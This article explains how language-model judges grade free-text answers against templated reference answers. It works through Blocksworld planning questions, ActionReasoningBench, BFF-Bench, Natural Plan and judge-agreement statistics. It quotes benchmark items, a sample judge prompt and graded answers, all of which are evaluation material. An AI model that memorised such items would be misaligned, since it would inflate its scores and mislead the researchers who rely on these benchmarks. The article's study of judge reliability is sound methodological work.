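# Checking answers against templated reference answers with an LLM judge: what agreement figures show

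## How a model checks an answer against a template

Grading by language model, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", scores free-text answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. One model answers the questions. A second model compares each answer with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers consider correct, and decides whether the two match. The first model's score is the share of its answers that the second model accepts. Researchers use this method mostly because it is cheaper than human grading. Testing fifty models on a thousand open questions requires fifty thousand gradings, which would take people a long time.

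The *judge* is the model that does the grading. It compares the *candidate answer*, the text being graded, with the *reference answer*, the text it is given as correct, and returns a *verdict*, here pass or fail. According to Schmidt's *ActuBench* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions for actuaries, Zheng and colleagues popularised model judges in 2023 for open-ended tasks, where the judge stood in for human preferences. A judge with a reference answer has the narrower task of deciding whether the candidate answer matches it.

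Sometimes a simple program that compares two strings of characters can check the answer without a model. If the only possible answers are "true" and "false", string comparison takes almost no computation and is rarely wrong. But it fails on free text, where a correct answer can be worded differently from the reference. The reference might be "block A is on the table" and the candidate "A is sitting on the table", which don't match even if the program ignores capitals and punctuation. String comparison also rejects a list that has the right items in a different order.

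A partial remedy is to extract the final answer from the response before comparing it. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, uses one prompt to have the solving model put its final answer inside a box marker, and a second to have a model extract that answer, strip the formatting and return nothing else. This removes the reasoning, where a correct number might appear by accident, but it doesn't settle whether √2/2 and 1/√2 are the same answer. A judge is still needed to do the mathematics or, when answers are in words, to understand the English.

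Here, a template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills, such as "block {X} is on top of block {Y}". If the program has computed that B is on A, it inserts the two names to produce a line of a *templated reference answer*. A script can produce thousands of these answers, and they are as reliable as the computation behind them. They are also stiff and repetitive, and no model would answer in quite those words. "Template" can also mean a form whose slots the judge fills in from the candidate answer, after which ordinary code does the comparison.

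### A small world of blocks

Templated references suit questions about planning because a program can compute the facts. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before an agent can carry it out, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the starting state to the goal.

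Blocksworld is the standard toy example. A robot hand moves blocks around on a table, one at a time. Take three blocks. A is on the table, B is on top of A, C is on the table by itself, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on top of C. The hand has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; X is no longer on the table or clear |
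| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear; X is no longer on Y or clear |

A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. B is on A, so the hand can't pick up A first. One plan that works is to unstack B from A, put down B, pick up A, and stack A on C. Without the second step, the plan fails because the hand is still holding B when it has to pick up A. The shortened plan still looks sensible, and a reader has to keep track of the hand to see the mistake.

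Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In PDDL the starting state above is a list of facts:

`(ontable a) (on b a) (ontable c) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty)`

Any fact missing from the list counts as false. The goal is `(on a c)`. Each action has a short definition with one field for its preconditions and one for its effects. Because the notation is exact, a planner can use it to search for a plan, and a plan validator can simulate a plan step by step and report whether it is executable and reaches the goal.

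### From a plan to a reference answer

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2025) turned problems of this kind into questions for language models. The paper first appeared in June 2024, and the models tested, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, are now outdated, but the benchmark is still a clear example of how templated references are made.

They began with eight domains, including Blocksworld, from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. In other domains, trucks and hoists move crates between depots, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms, or satellites turn and take pictures. For each problem, a planner and a validator supplied a starting state and a sequence of actions that could be carried out from that state.

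A sequence of actions doesn't answer a question by itself, so scripts translated the domains, states and plans into answer set programming, a logic language in which a solver derives what follows from a set of rules. The solver then computed which facts hold after each action. In the three-block world this is easy to do by hand. There are sixteen possible facts: six that one block is on another, three that a block is on the table, three that a block is clear, three that the hand is holding a block, and one that the hand is empty. After the hand unstacks B from A, five of these are true and eleven are false. The hand holds B, and A and C are both clear and both on the table.

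Next, a Python script turned the computed facts into questions and answers of six kinds:

- Fluent tracking asks for the properties of one object after the actions. (A fluent is a property that actions can change.)
- State tracking asks the same about the whole state.
- Action executability asks which actions are possible now, or which action in a sequence is the first impossible one, after the script has swapped in an illegal step.
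- Effects of actions asks what becomes true if the hand does one more thing.
- Numerical questions ask for a count, such as the number of blocks on the table.
- Composite questions combine up to three of the other kinds.

One published example has seven blocks. The hand unstacks block b3 from b7, and the question asks for all properties of b7, including the negated ones. There are fifteen basic facts about b7, leaving aside whether a block can sit on itself. Two are true: b7 is clear, and it is on top of b6. The others are negative, such as "b7 is not on top of b1". The example comes from the harder half of the benchmark, which includes *ramifications*, or indirect effects. These add three more facts. A block is stable only if it is clear and on the table, so b7 is not stable. It therefore can't be painted, and so it isn't on display. A complete reference for this question has eighteen statements,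 nearly all of them negative. The entire seven-block state has 64 basic facts, not counting ramifications.

Finally, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, rephrased the questions to make them sound more like natural English. Three annotators rated 65 templated and 65 rephrased questions for naturalness on a five-point scale, and the average rose slightly, from 4.2 to 4.5. The examples in the judge's prompt show that the reference answers kept their template wording.

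The resulting test set has 3,498 questions, with sequences of up to 19 actions. Of the questions, 2,195 require a "true" or "false" answer, which is checked by exact string matching. The other 1,303 require a free-text answer.

### What the judge receives

For the free-text answers, Handa and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct again, this time as the judge. They instructed it to evaluate whether the response and the "ground truth" are "semantically the same", give its reasoning, and then write "True" or "False". Much of the grading policy is in the seven worked examples that come before the real case.

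In the first example, the candidate answer names three locations connected to a fourth. The reference gives the same three connections in six sentences, stating each in both directions and alternating between two phrasings. The model verdict is "True", so a short answer isn't penalized for leaving out the reference's repetition. In the seventh example, the candidate answer states that a robot is carrying ball 6, which agrees with the reference, but also that ball 6 is in room 4. The verdict is "False", because one contradiction is enough to make an answer wrong even if it also contains the correct statement.

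The prompt has slots for only two texts, the response and the reference. The judge doesn't get the question, the rules of the domain or the starting state, so it can't solve the problem itself and can only compare the two texts.

A similarity score takes less computation than a 70-billion-parameter model, but it can rate a wrong answer above a correct one. Handa and colleagues ran BERTScore, which measures how close the words of two texts lie in a language model's internal representation, and they print two cases where it goes wrong. The answer "rgripper1 is free" means the same as the reference "robot1's rgripper1 is available", but it scores 0.71. A long list of map connections, many of them false, scores 0.89 because its sentences are similar in form and subject to those in its reference.

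The same pattern appears on a larger scale in counting questions. For sequences of one action, GPT-4o's answers to these questions averaged a BERTScore of 87 out of 100, but the judge passed only about 9% of its answers to such questions. BERTScore can be high for a wrong answer because a wrong number looks much like a right one. The two figures come from runs with different prompting, but that difference is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

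The judge got both printed cases right, but in the second it named two false connections and missed that the answer left out the robot's position. If that omission had been the answer's only error, the same lapse would have led the judge to accept a wrong answer. Handa and colleagues list the judge among the benchmark's limitations and call it imperfect.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rephrased the questions, graded the answers, and was also one of the models under test. On free-text questions with a single action, with three solved examples in each prompt, it gave its own answers 53.7% and GPT-4o's 54.5%. Researchers have looked for leniency by LLM judges towards their own answers, and with scores this close, even a slight leniency would distort the comparison.

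### A prompt and a graded answer

A bare-bones judge prompt for questions like these could run as follows:

> You will receive a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. Treat the reference as correct. Do not solve the problem yourself. Pass the candidate if it states or implies every fact in the reference and contradicts none of them. Ignore differences in wording and order. Give one sentence of reasoning, then write PASS or FAIL.

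Here it is at work on the three blocks from before.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Block B is on block A. Blocks A and C are on the table. The hand is empty. The hand now unstacks B from A. List every property of block A, including those that do not hold. |
| Reference answer | block A is on the table, block A is clear, the hand is not holding block A, block A is not on top of block B, block A is not on top of block C, block B is not on top of block A, block C is not on top of block A |
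| Candidate answer | A is on the table with nothing on top of it. It isn't resting on B or C, and the hand isn't holding it. |
| Judge's reasoning | The candidate covers all seven facts, since "nothing on top of it" rules out both B and C. |
| Verdict | PASS |

The reference has seven statements and the candidate has two sentences, and no statement appears word for word in both. The judge has to match one phrase in the candidate to several statements in the reference. Language models are good at this kind of matching, which is the reason to use one as the judge.

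Suppose the candidate had been just "A is on the table and clear." Under the rules of Blocksworld, those two facts entail the other five. A block on the table isn't on another block, and a clear block has nothing on top of it and isn't in the hand. The question asked for every property, so a strict teacher would fail this answer. The words "states or implies" in the prompt support a pass, but only if the judge already knows the rules of Blocksworld, which the prompt doesn't contain.

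Or suppose the candidate had given all seven facts and added that the hand is empty, which is false because the hand is holding B. The reference's only fact about the hand is that it isn't holding A, which is also true of an empty hand. The extra claim therefore contradicts none of the reference's facts, and a judge that follows the prompt exactly will pass the answer.

Whoever writes the prompt decides cases like these in advance, often without noticing. The wording in ActionReasoningBench, "semantically the same", resolves neither case. The worked examples help with some cases, and the judge decides the rest.

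### Comparing, or deciding what is correct

The sample prompt forbids the judge to solve the problem. Schmidt gives the same instruction in ActuBench, in more detail. The tested model sees only an exam question and responds in free text with brief reasoning and a final answer. The judge then receives the question, that response and the known correct answer. It returns the final answer it extracted, a short note of its reasoning, a yes-or-no verdict, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The instruction limits the judge to looking for meaningful differences between the extracted answer and the correct one, with small numerical tolerances allowed. The judge may not re-solve the problem or argue for another answer.

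Handa and colleagues withheld the question so that the judge could only compare the answer with the reference. Schmidt shows the judge the question and relies on an instruction to limit it to that comparison, which works only as far as the model follows the instruction. Seeing the question can help the judge identify, for instance, which unit the answer should be in or which of several numbers in a response matters.

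Comparing answers is less separate from solving the problem than the instruction suggests. One published multiple-choice item from ActuBench asks for the two parameters of a log-normal distribution, and the correct answer is a mean parameter of 3.786 and a variance parameter of 0.36. A free-text response that gave 3.79 and "a standard deviation of 0.6" on the log scale would also be correct, but to recognize this the judge would have to accept the rounding and square 0.6. This is far less work than re-solving the problem, but a judge that did no mathematics at all would reject the correct answer.

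The alternative is to ask the judge whether the candidate answer is *correct* and to supply the reference as help. Such a judge can accept a good answer that the reference didn't anticipate, and it may catch errors in the reference. But its verdicts then depend on how well it can solve the problem itself. If it is weaker than the model it grades, it will sometimes reject correct answers, most often on the hard questions that a benchmark is meant to test.

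The right instruction depends on how many correct answers a question has. Schmidt's question-writing prompt requires a single best answer under any reasonable reading, so comparison with the reference makes sense. It also makes sense for ActionReasoningBench's questions about states, because a given sequence of actions leads to exactly one state. It makes much less sense for plans, because different plans can reach the same goal. Suppose the goal in the three-block world is for A to be clear and the hand to be empty, and the reference plan is to unstack B from A and put B down. A candidate plan that unstacks B from A and stacks it on C also reaches the goal, but a judge told only to compare should fail it.

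The details of the instruction may also affect the scores. In ActuBench, the best result was 98% on the multiple-choice questions and 87% under the judge. Weaker models often scored higher under the judge, a number of them by 10 to 20 points. Schmidt attributes this to the judge's looser matching of numbers. That could well be right, but the two halves of the benchmark share no questions, and the judge's half consists entirely of calculations, so the difference could also come from the questions themselves.

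### Grading the models, checking the judge

This process produces two kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse. *Evaluation* measures the tested models by the share of their answers that the judge passes, which was 54.5% for GPT-4o on those single-action questions. In *validation*, someone other than the judge, usually a person, labels a sample of the same answers, and the researchers count how often the judge's verdict matches the label. An agreement rate of 92% would describe the judge's performance on that sample and have no direct bearing on how well GPT-4o plans.

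An evaluation score and its standard error are both calculated as if every verdict were correct. Handa and colleagues report a score of 54.5% for GPT-4o, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The textbook formula gives the same standard error, √(0.545 × 0.455 / 434) ≈ 0.024, for the roughly 434 free-text questions at each sequence length. This figure covers the chance variation in which questions ended up in the test. It does not account for a judge that passes wrong answers or fails right ones, and adding questions would shrink it without making the judge more accurate.

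Researchers can publish an evaluation without validating it. Schmidt compared 39 models across the two halves of ActuBench without checking how far a different judge would have agreed, and calls that check the most important methodological follow-up. The check would be useful, but it would only compare one judge with another. Two models can return the same wrong verdict, for example if both accept the same careless rounding.

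## What the reference answer adds, and what happens when it is wrong

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations for testing chatbots, includes a question about the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). A judge without a reference has to work out the area before it can grade an answer. A judge with a reference that ends in "the area is 3" only has to find the final number in the candidate answer and check whether it is 3. Comparing two texts is usually much easier than solving the problem.

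In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a reference answer helps when GPT-4 is the judge. They used ten mathematics questions, each answered by two weak models of the time, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 graded each pair of answers in both orders, giving twenty gradings per prompt, and a grading counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 of the 20 gradings with the ordinary prompt, 6 with a prompt that told it to solve the problem first, and 3 with a reference answer.

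Twenty gradings is a tiny sample and GPT-4 is long out of date, but the source of the reference matters. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question separately, without the candidate answers, and pasted its solution into the judge's prompt, so the reference contained nothing that GPT-4 couldn't produce by itself. It helped because a solution written beforehand can't pick up the candidate's errors. GPT-4 could solve a simple problem when asked separately and still go wrong with a faulty solution in front of it. Even when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, it often made exactly the mistake in the answer it was grading.

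This can only work for questions that the judge is able to answer.

### Questions the judge gets wrong itself

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, looked at what happens with the other questions. They worked with analysts at a financial services company to write BFF-Bench, which has 160 business and finance questions in 80 two-turn conversations. Each question took about an hour to create. In one, a firm leases telephones for two years for payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, and the question asks how the lease affects the accounts after nine months. (The expense is $7,875 and the firm has paid only $3,000, so it has to accrue another $4,875.)

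Krumdick and colleagues also included 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, bringing the total to 200. Six models answered every question, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses. The labellers had to mark a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. They reached no consensus, or agreed on "not sure", for about 13% of the responses. The researchers dropped these, leaving 1,036.

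Five of the six models then served as judges. Each judge graded every response five times, and the majority verdict counted. The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so the responses could be split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. Each judge graded without a reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a person. The table gives agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

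| Judge | Right itself: no reference | Right itself: own answer | Right itself: human reference | Wrong itself: no reference | Wrong itself: own answer | Wrong itself: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
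| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o's verdicts on questions it had got wrong were barely better than chance without a reference, and using its own answer as the reference didn't help. With a human-written reference, kappa rose to 0.81. The margins of error are wide, about 0.13 either way for the 0.81, but all five judges show the same large jump. It's safer to compare the three reference conditions, which cover the same responses, than the "right itself" and "wrong itself" halves of the table, because kappa depends on how many responses are correct and the halves cover different ones.

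Most of this is not visible in an overall figure, because GPT-4o had answered 68% of BFF-Bench and 75% of the MT-Bench questions correctly, and its verdicts were nearly worthless only on the remaining minority. But those were the questions it found hardest, and a benchmark needs reliable grading on hard questions to tell strong models apart. Over all questions, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.47 without a reference, 0.52 with its own answer and 0.68 with the human reference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, reached 0.63 with human references, which was higher than GPT-4o's kappa with its own answers.

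A person doesn't need to write the reference. Krumdick and colleagues also tried references that GPT-4o had written and people had judged correct, and the human-written references lost much of their advantage. They conclude that correctness matters more than style, which is encouraging for references generated by a program.

The study may make the human references look somewhat better than they are, because the annotators saw the same references and were told to grade "as if the reference is correct". A judge given the human reference was therefore using the same answer as the people it was compared with. The references were good, since the analysts had checked every one in BFF-Bench at least twice. But where a reference is wrong, the judge and the annotators will tend to make the same error, and this counts as agreement.

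In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare how a much newer judge, Gemini 3 Pro, assesses plans with and without a reference. On 720 samples, it agreed with the human labels 92.22% of the time with a reference and 80.83% without one, or 56 disagreements compared with 138.

The reference has a different role here because a task in this benchmark can have many acceptable plans. The grading rules don't count a departure from the reference as an error if the plan is still feasible and meets the constraints. The reference shows the judge one plan that works, including steps that the candidate's plan may lack without a careless reader noticing. Giving the judge the reference removed more than half of the disagreements.

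### Three kinds of faulty reference

MT-Bench's reference answer to the triangle question gives the area as 0, when the correct area is 3. GPT-4 wrote the reference and changed a −3 to a +3 partway through the calculation, so the terms cancelled and it concluded that the three points lie on a line. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references for all 40 questions they had taken from MT-Bench, found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent, and corrected those by hand before using them.

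The simplest fault is a wrong reference answer. If the reference contains a sign error, a judge that compares answers with it will fail every model that does the geometry correctly and pass a model that makes the same error.

A reference answer can also be correct without being the only correct answer. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found such references in Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of planning tasks in ordinary language. Some of its calendar questions ask for a meeting time that suits everyone and have more than one correct answer, but the benchmark lists only one. A judge that only compares answers with the reference will reject the other correct times. This fault won't make it accept a wrong answer, because any answer that matches the reference is correct.

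The third fault is an unstated convention. Natural Plan's trip-planning task requires an itinerary through several cities, with a set number of days in each and direct flights between them. According to La Malfa and colleagues, the task's ground truth counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the departure city.

Suppose a traveller wants five days in Rome and four in Oslo, and flies on day 5. If the day of the flight counts for both cities, Rome takes days 1 to 5, Oslo takes days 5 to 8, and the trip lasts eight days. If it counts only for Rome, Oslo takes days 6 to 9 and the trip lasts nine. Each further flight adds a day to the difference, so with six cities the two schedules finish five days apart. If the question fixes the two-city trip at eight days, a model that counts the flight day only for Rome will find no solution.

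La Malfa and colleagues noticed the problem because the scores looked odd. They ran each model on 50 problems per task, three times over, with GPT-5-mini comparing the plans with the ground truth. These are the success rates for two of the models when they answered directly:

| Model | Calendar scheduling | Meeting planning | Trip planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 85.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 84.4% | 98.4% |

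GPT-5-mini scored 88% on calendars and 2% on trips. La Malfa and colleagues read through the items and found that the scoring method lowers the measured accuracy of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so the trip scores alone are a misleading measure of how well OpenAI's models plan trips. They don't give corrected scores or name GPT-5.4, but the same explanation very likely covers much of the gap there too. It's hard to think of a difference in ability that would produce scores of 5% and 98% on one task but nearly equal scores on meeting planning.

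The low scores in that table are not necessarily errors by the judge. If the reference has Oslo starting on day 5 and the candidate has it starting on day 6, a judge that compares them correctly returns a fail, so a better judge would give the same low scores.

Each fault needs a different fix. If the reference is wrong, someone has to correct it. If a question has several right answers, the benchmark has to list them all or check the candidate answer against the question's constraints instead of the reference. An unstated convention is the easiest to fix, because one added sentence in the question ("count the day of a flight as a day in both cities") would make it explicit.

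In practice it can be hard to tell which fault one is looking at. One published BFF-Bench question asks for the loan-to-value ratio of a $183,160,000 class of securities against property valued at $550,750,000, and adds that the reader should keep in mind a required "credit risk retention" of 5%. The reference subtracts the retained amount from the property's value before dividing and gets 34.53%. Plain division gives 33.26%. The question doesn't say to subtract anything, so a model that divides directly might be wrong about finance, or it might only be unaware of a convention. (The follow-up question does call for plain division, and there the reference gives 33.24%, a small slip that survived the checking. The annotators' rules allowed for rounding, so it probably did no harm.)

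### When the reference contradicts what the judge has learned

A judge could notice that a reference is false and ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) deliberately supplied false references to test how often this happens.

The researchers took about 3,450 factual questions from four existing sets, kept the true reference for each and made a false one. GPT-4o then wrote a sentence-long answer to match each reference, which gave every question two references, two candidate answers and four ways to pair them. For example, for a question about how many University of California schools there are, the true reference is 10 and the false one is 126, and each candidate answer states one of these numbers in a full sentence. The judge's prompt makes the reference the standard, so the judge should pass an answer that matches the reference and fail one that doesn't,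 even when the reference is false. People checked the false references and the candidate answers by hand.

Some of the false references were made by randomly swapping in an answer of the same type from another question in the same set, such as a number for a number or a person for a person. Thirteen models served as judges. The table shows how often five of them gave the right verdict with random swaps on one of the sets, NQ-Open, which consists of general-knowledge questions.

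| Reference and answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 30B, thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reference, true answer | Pass | 94.5% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| True reference, false answer | Fail | 98.5% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| False reference, true answer | Fail | 91.7% | 94.5% | 88.7% | 83.6% | 92.6% |
| False reference, matching answer | Pass | 26.8% | 45.3% | 50.6% | 98.2% | 98.7% |

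In the last row, GPT-4o marked nearly three-quarters of the answers wrong, even though they repeat the reference almost word for word. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it marked 86% of them wrong.

To find the cause, Lee and colleagues tried another kind of swap. They took questions that a judge itself answered differently from the true reference, and made the judge's own answer the new reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. So these models could compare two texts well enough, but they judged less accurately when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. In line with this, the loss was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has less settled knowledge.

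On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 37 points lower with random false references than with true ones. Telling it to rely solely on the reference narrowed the gap only to 23 points, and asking it to reason before the verdict widened it to 40. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the model had used its own knowledge to argue against the reference. For example, when the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the reference and the candidate answer were both the actor Bing Russell, but GPT-4o reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and failed the candidate.

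Lee and colleagues stress that larger models did no better than smaller ones, which is true of the older models they compare. The results are quite different for GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3 30B, in the last two columns of the table. Both reason at length before they answer, and both passed over 98% of the answers that matched a false reference. Judges in use at the end of 2026 are mostly newer than either, so I would not expect GPT-4o's failure to be typical of them. But as the row above shows, GPT-5 still passed about 7% of the true answers that it should have failed under the false reference, and the thinking Qwen3 model passed about 16%.

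Random swaps also exaggerate the problem, because few benchmarks contain a reference as absurd as Bing Russell. Judges seem to accept a false reference more readily when the error is less absurd. Lee and colleagues also tested plausible false references, such as one famous goalkeeper in place of another. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o passed 71% of the answers that matched these references, and Llama 3.1 70B passed 94%.

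Krumdick and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave their judges wrong references: the judges accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones. A reference unrelated to the question didn't have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one or none. Judges sometimes passed an answer that conflicted with the wrong reference, mostly because they misread the two texts as agreeing. Only GPT-4o overruled the reference on purpose. In the paper's example, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o pointed this out and passed the correct answer.

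Whether that verdict was an error depends on what the judge is for. Lee and colleagues would count it as one, because the reference defines what is correct. A researcher who wants to know which models understand annuities would welcome it. But if a judge sometimes follows the reference and sometimes its own knowledge, the final score doesn't show which it used for which question. A judge would be more useful if it followed the reference and flagged any reference it doubted, so that a person could correct it. The annotators for *No Free Labels* were likewise told to report any error in the reference but grade as if it were right.

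### What a template repeats

A templated reference won't contain a slip like the one in the triangle question, because a program doesn't drop a minus sign in one calculation out of forty or accidentally leave out a "not".

If a rule is wrong, though, every reference answer that depends on it is wrong too. Suppose that whoever wrote the domain file for the three-block world forgot that a block is no longer clear once another is stacked on it. The hand unstacks B from A and stacks it on C. The program computes that B is on C and that C is still clear, and the template turns this into the fluent sentence "block B is on top of block C, block C is clear". The same error will appear in the reference answer to every question that asks about a block just after another has been stacked on it.

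A plan validator that reads the same file won't catch this, because it checks plans against the rules in that file. It would even accept a plan in which the hand then stacks A on C, where B already is.

Suppose a person writes 1,000 references and gets 3% of them wrong. Those 30 references will have unrelated mistakes and will lower the scores of good models by roughly similar amounts. The faulty domain file might make 400 of 1,000 references wrong, all in the same way. A model that tracks the blocks correctly would fail those 400 questions, while a model that happens to make the same mistake would pass them and score higher. An unstated convention distorts scores in the same way. In Natural Plan's trips, the way of counting days affects every itinerary with a flight, which is how it could put some models' scores close to zero and another's near 100%.

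Carefully reading one affected reference can reveal the error, and adding one line to the file corrects every affected reference, whereas the 15 bad references in MT-Bench needed 15 separate corrections. It makes sense to check templated references by rule, with at least one worked example for each action and each type of question, because a random sample can easily miss a rule that only a few questions use.

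The judge is unlikely to catch a wrong reference. No model has learned from its training data whether block b7 is clear in a particular puzzle, so a false reference about b7 contradicts nothing in that data. Handa and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the table above, often rejected answers that matched an absurd reference, but their questions were about the real world. The judge in ActionReasoningBench, which saw only the answer and the reference, would very probably have applied a wrong reference just as it would a right one, and a human grader working from the same reference would have agreed with it.

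## What an agreement percentage measures

Even when every reference answer and every human label is right, an agreement percentage leaves a lot out. It counts a wrong answer that the judge accepts and a correct answer that the judge rejects as the same kind of miss. It also depends on how many of the sampled answers were correct in the first place. A table with four cells keeps these things apart:

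| | Label: correct | Label: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | Correct pass | False pass |
| Judge fails | False fail | Correct fail |

Many validation studies print only the agreement, or a few percentages, and leave out the four counts.

Sun and colleagues report agreement, precision and recall (also called sensitivity) for each judge they tried on their 720 labelled plans, and we can calculate the counts from those three percentages. Gemini 3 Pro's 92.22% agreement with the reference means 664 matches and 56 errors. Its recall of 97.09% means about 3 false fails for every 100 correct passes, and its precision of 90.11% means about 11 false passes for every 100 correct passes. The 56 errors are therefore about 14% of the correct passes, which gives 401 correct passes, 12 false fails and 44 false passes.

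| Gemini 3 Pro | Label: correct | Label: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 401 | 44 | 445 |
| Fails | 12 | 263 | 275 |
| Total | 413 | 307 | 720 |

These counts are a reconstruction, but a safe one. The paper gives six sets of percentages, and all six lead to the same 413 correct plans. (Its separate breakdown by the model that wrote each plan points to 414, a difference too small to matter here.)

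| Measure | Formula | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | correct answers ÷ all answers | 413 ÷ 720 = 57.4% |
| Agreement | (correct passes + correct fails) ÷ all answers | 664 ÷ 720 = 92.2% |
| Sensitivity | correct passes ÷ correct answers | 401 ÷ 413 = 97.1% |
| Specificity | correct fails ÷ wrong answers | 263 ÷ 307 = 85.7% |
| Precision | correct passes ÷ all passes | 401 ÷ 445 = 90.1% |

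Gemini 3 Pro was wrong about 8% of the plans overall, but it accepted 14% of the bad ones. It therefore caught only 86% of the bad plans, even though its agreement was 92%.

### The judge with higher agreement passes more bad plans

The same arithmetic works for the other judges in the comparison. The last row is Gemini 3 Pro judging without a reference answer, and the last column is Cohen's kappa.

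| Judge | Correct passes | False passes | False fails | Correct fails | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 401 | 44 | 12 | 263 | 92.2% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 380 | 42 | 33 | 265 | 89.6% | 92.0% | 86.3% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 359 | 28 | 54 | 279 | 88.6% | 86.9% | 90.9% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 373 | 114 | 40 | 193 | 78.6% | 90.3% | 62.9% | 0.55 |
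| Qwen3-VL-235B | 322 | 88 | 91 | 219 | 75.1% | 78.0% | 71.3% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference | 371 | 96 | 42 | 211 | 80.8% | 89.8% | 68.7% | 0.60 |

GPT-5 accepted fewer bad plans than Gemini 3 Pro (28 against 44), but its agreement is lower because it rejected more good plans (54 against 12).

Sun and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro as their main judge, which is the right choice if false passes and false fails are equally harmful. But a false pass does more harm than a false fail if an agent will carry out every plan that passes, using real accounts and real money. GPT-5 made 16 fewer false passes than Gemini 3 Pro and 42 more false fails, so it becomes the better judge once a false pass is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false fail.

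The last row also shows how a reference raised agreement by eleven points. Without the reference, Gemini 3 Pro made 52 more false passes and 30 more false fails, so the reference mostly helped it reject bad plans.

Errors can be much more one-sided than this, even when agreement is almost the same. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, used a model to grade GPT-4o's answers against official ones. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers, almost the same as GPT-5 on the plans. But false fails made up 10.8% of all the answers and false passes only 0.9%. The judge caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the correct ones, often because an answer was consistent with the official one but less specific.

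### When most answers are correct

Agreement is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the base rate supplies the weights:

agreement = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

So a judge's agreement changes with the share of correct answers, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 20% of the plans had been correct, the sensitivities and specificities in the table would give Gemini 3 Pro 88.0% agreement and GPT-5 90.1%, reversing their ranking. Their agreement would be equal if about 34% of the plans were correct.

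A base rate that low is plausible. When Sun and colleagues had models write a complete plan in advance, seven of the twelve models scored below 25%. GPT-5 may well have the higher agreement of the judges on plans by those seven, if each judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They might not, since a weak model's mistakes may be easier to spot.

At the other extreme, take 1,000 answers of which 950 are correct. A "judge" that passes everything without reading it agrees with the labels 95% of the time. Compare it with a judge that catches 45 of the 50 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 55 correct ones:

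| Judge | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 95.0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Catches 45 of 50 wrong answers | 94.0% | 94.2% | 90% | 0.57 |

By agreement, the judge that does no work is the better one.

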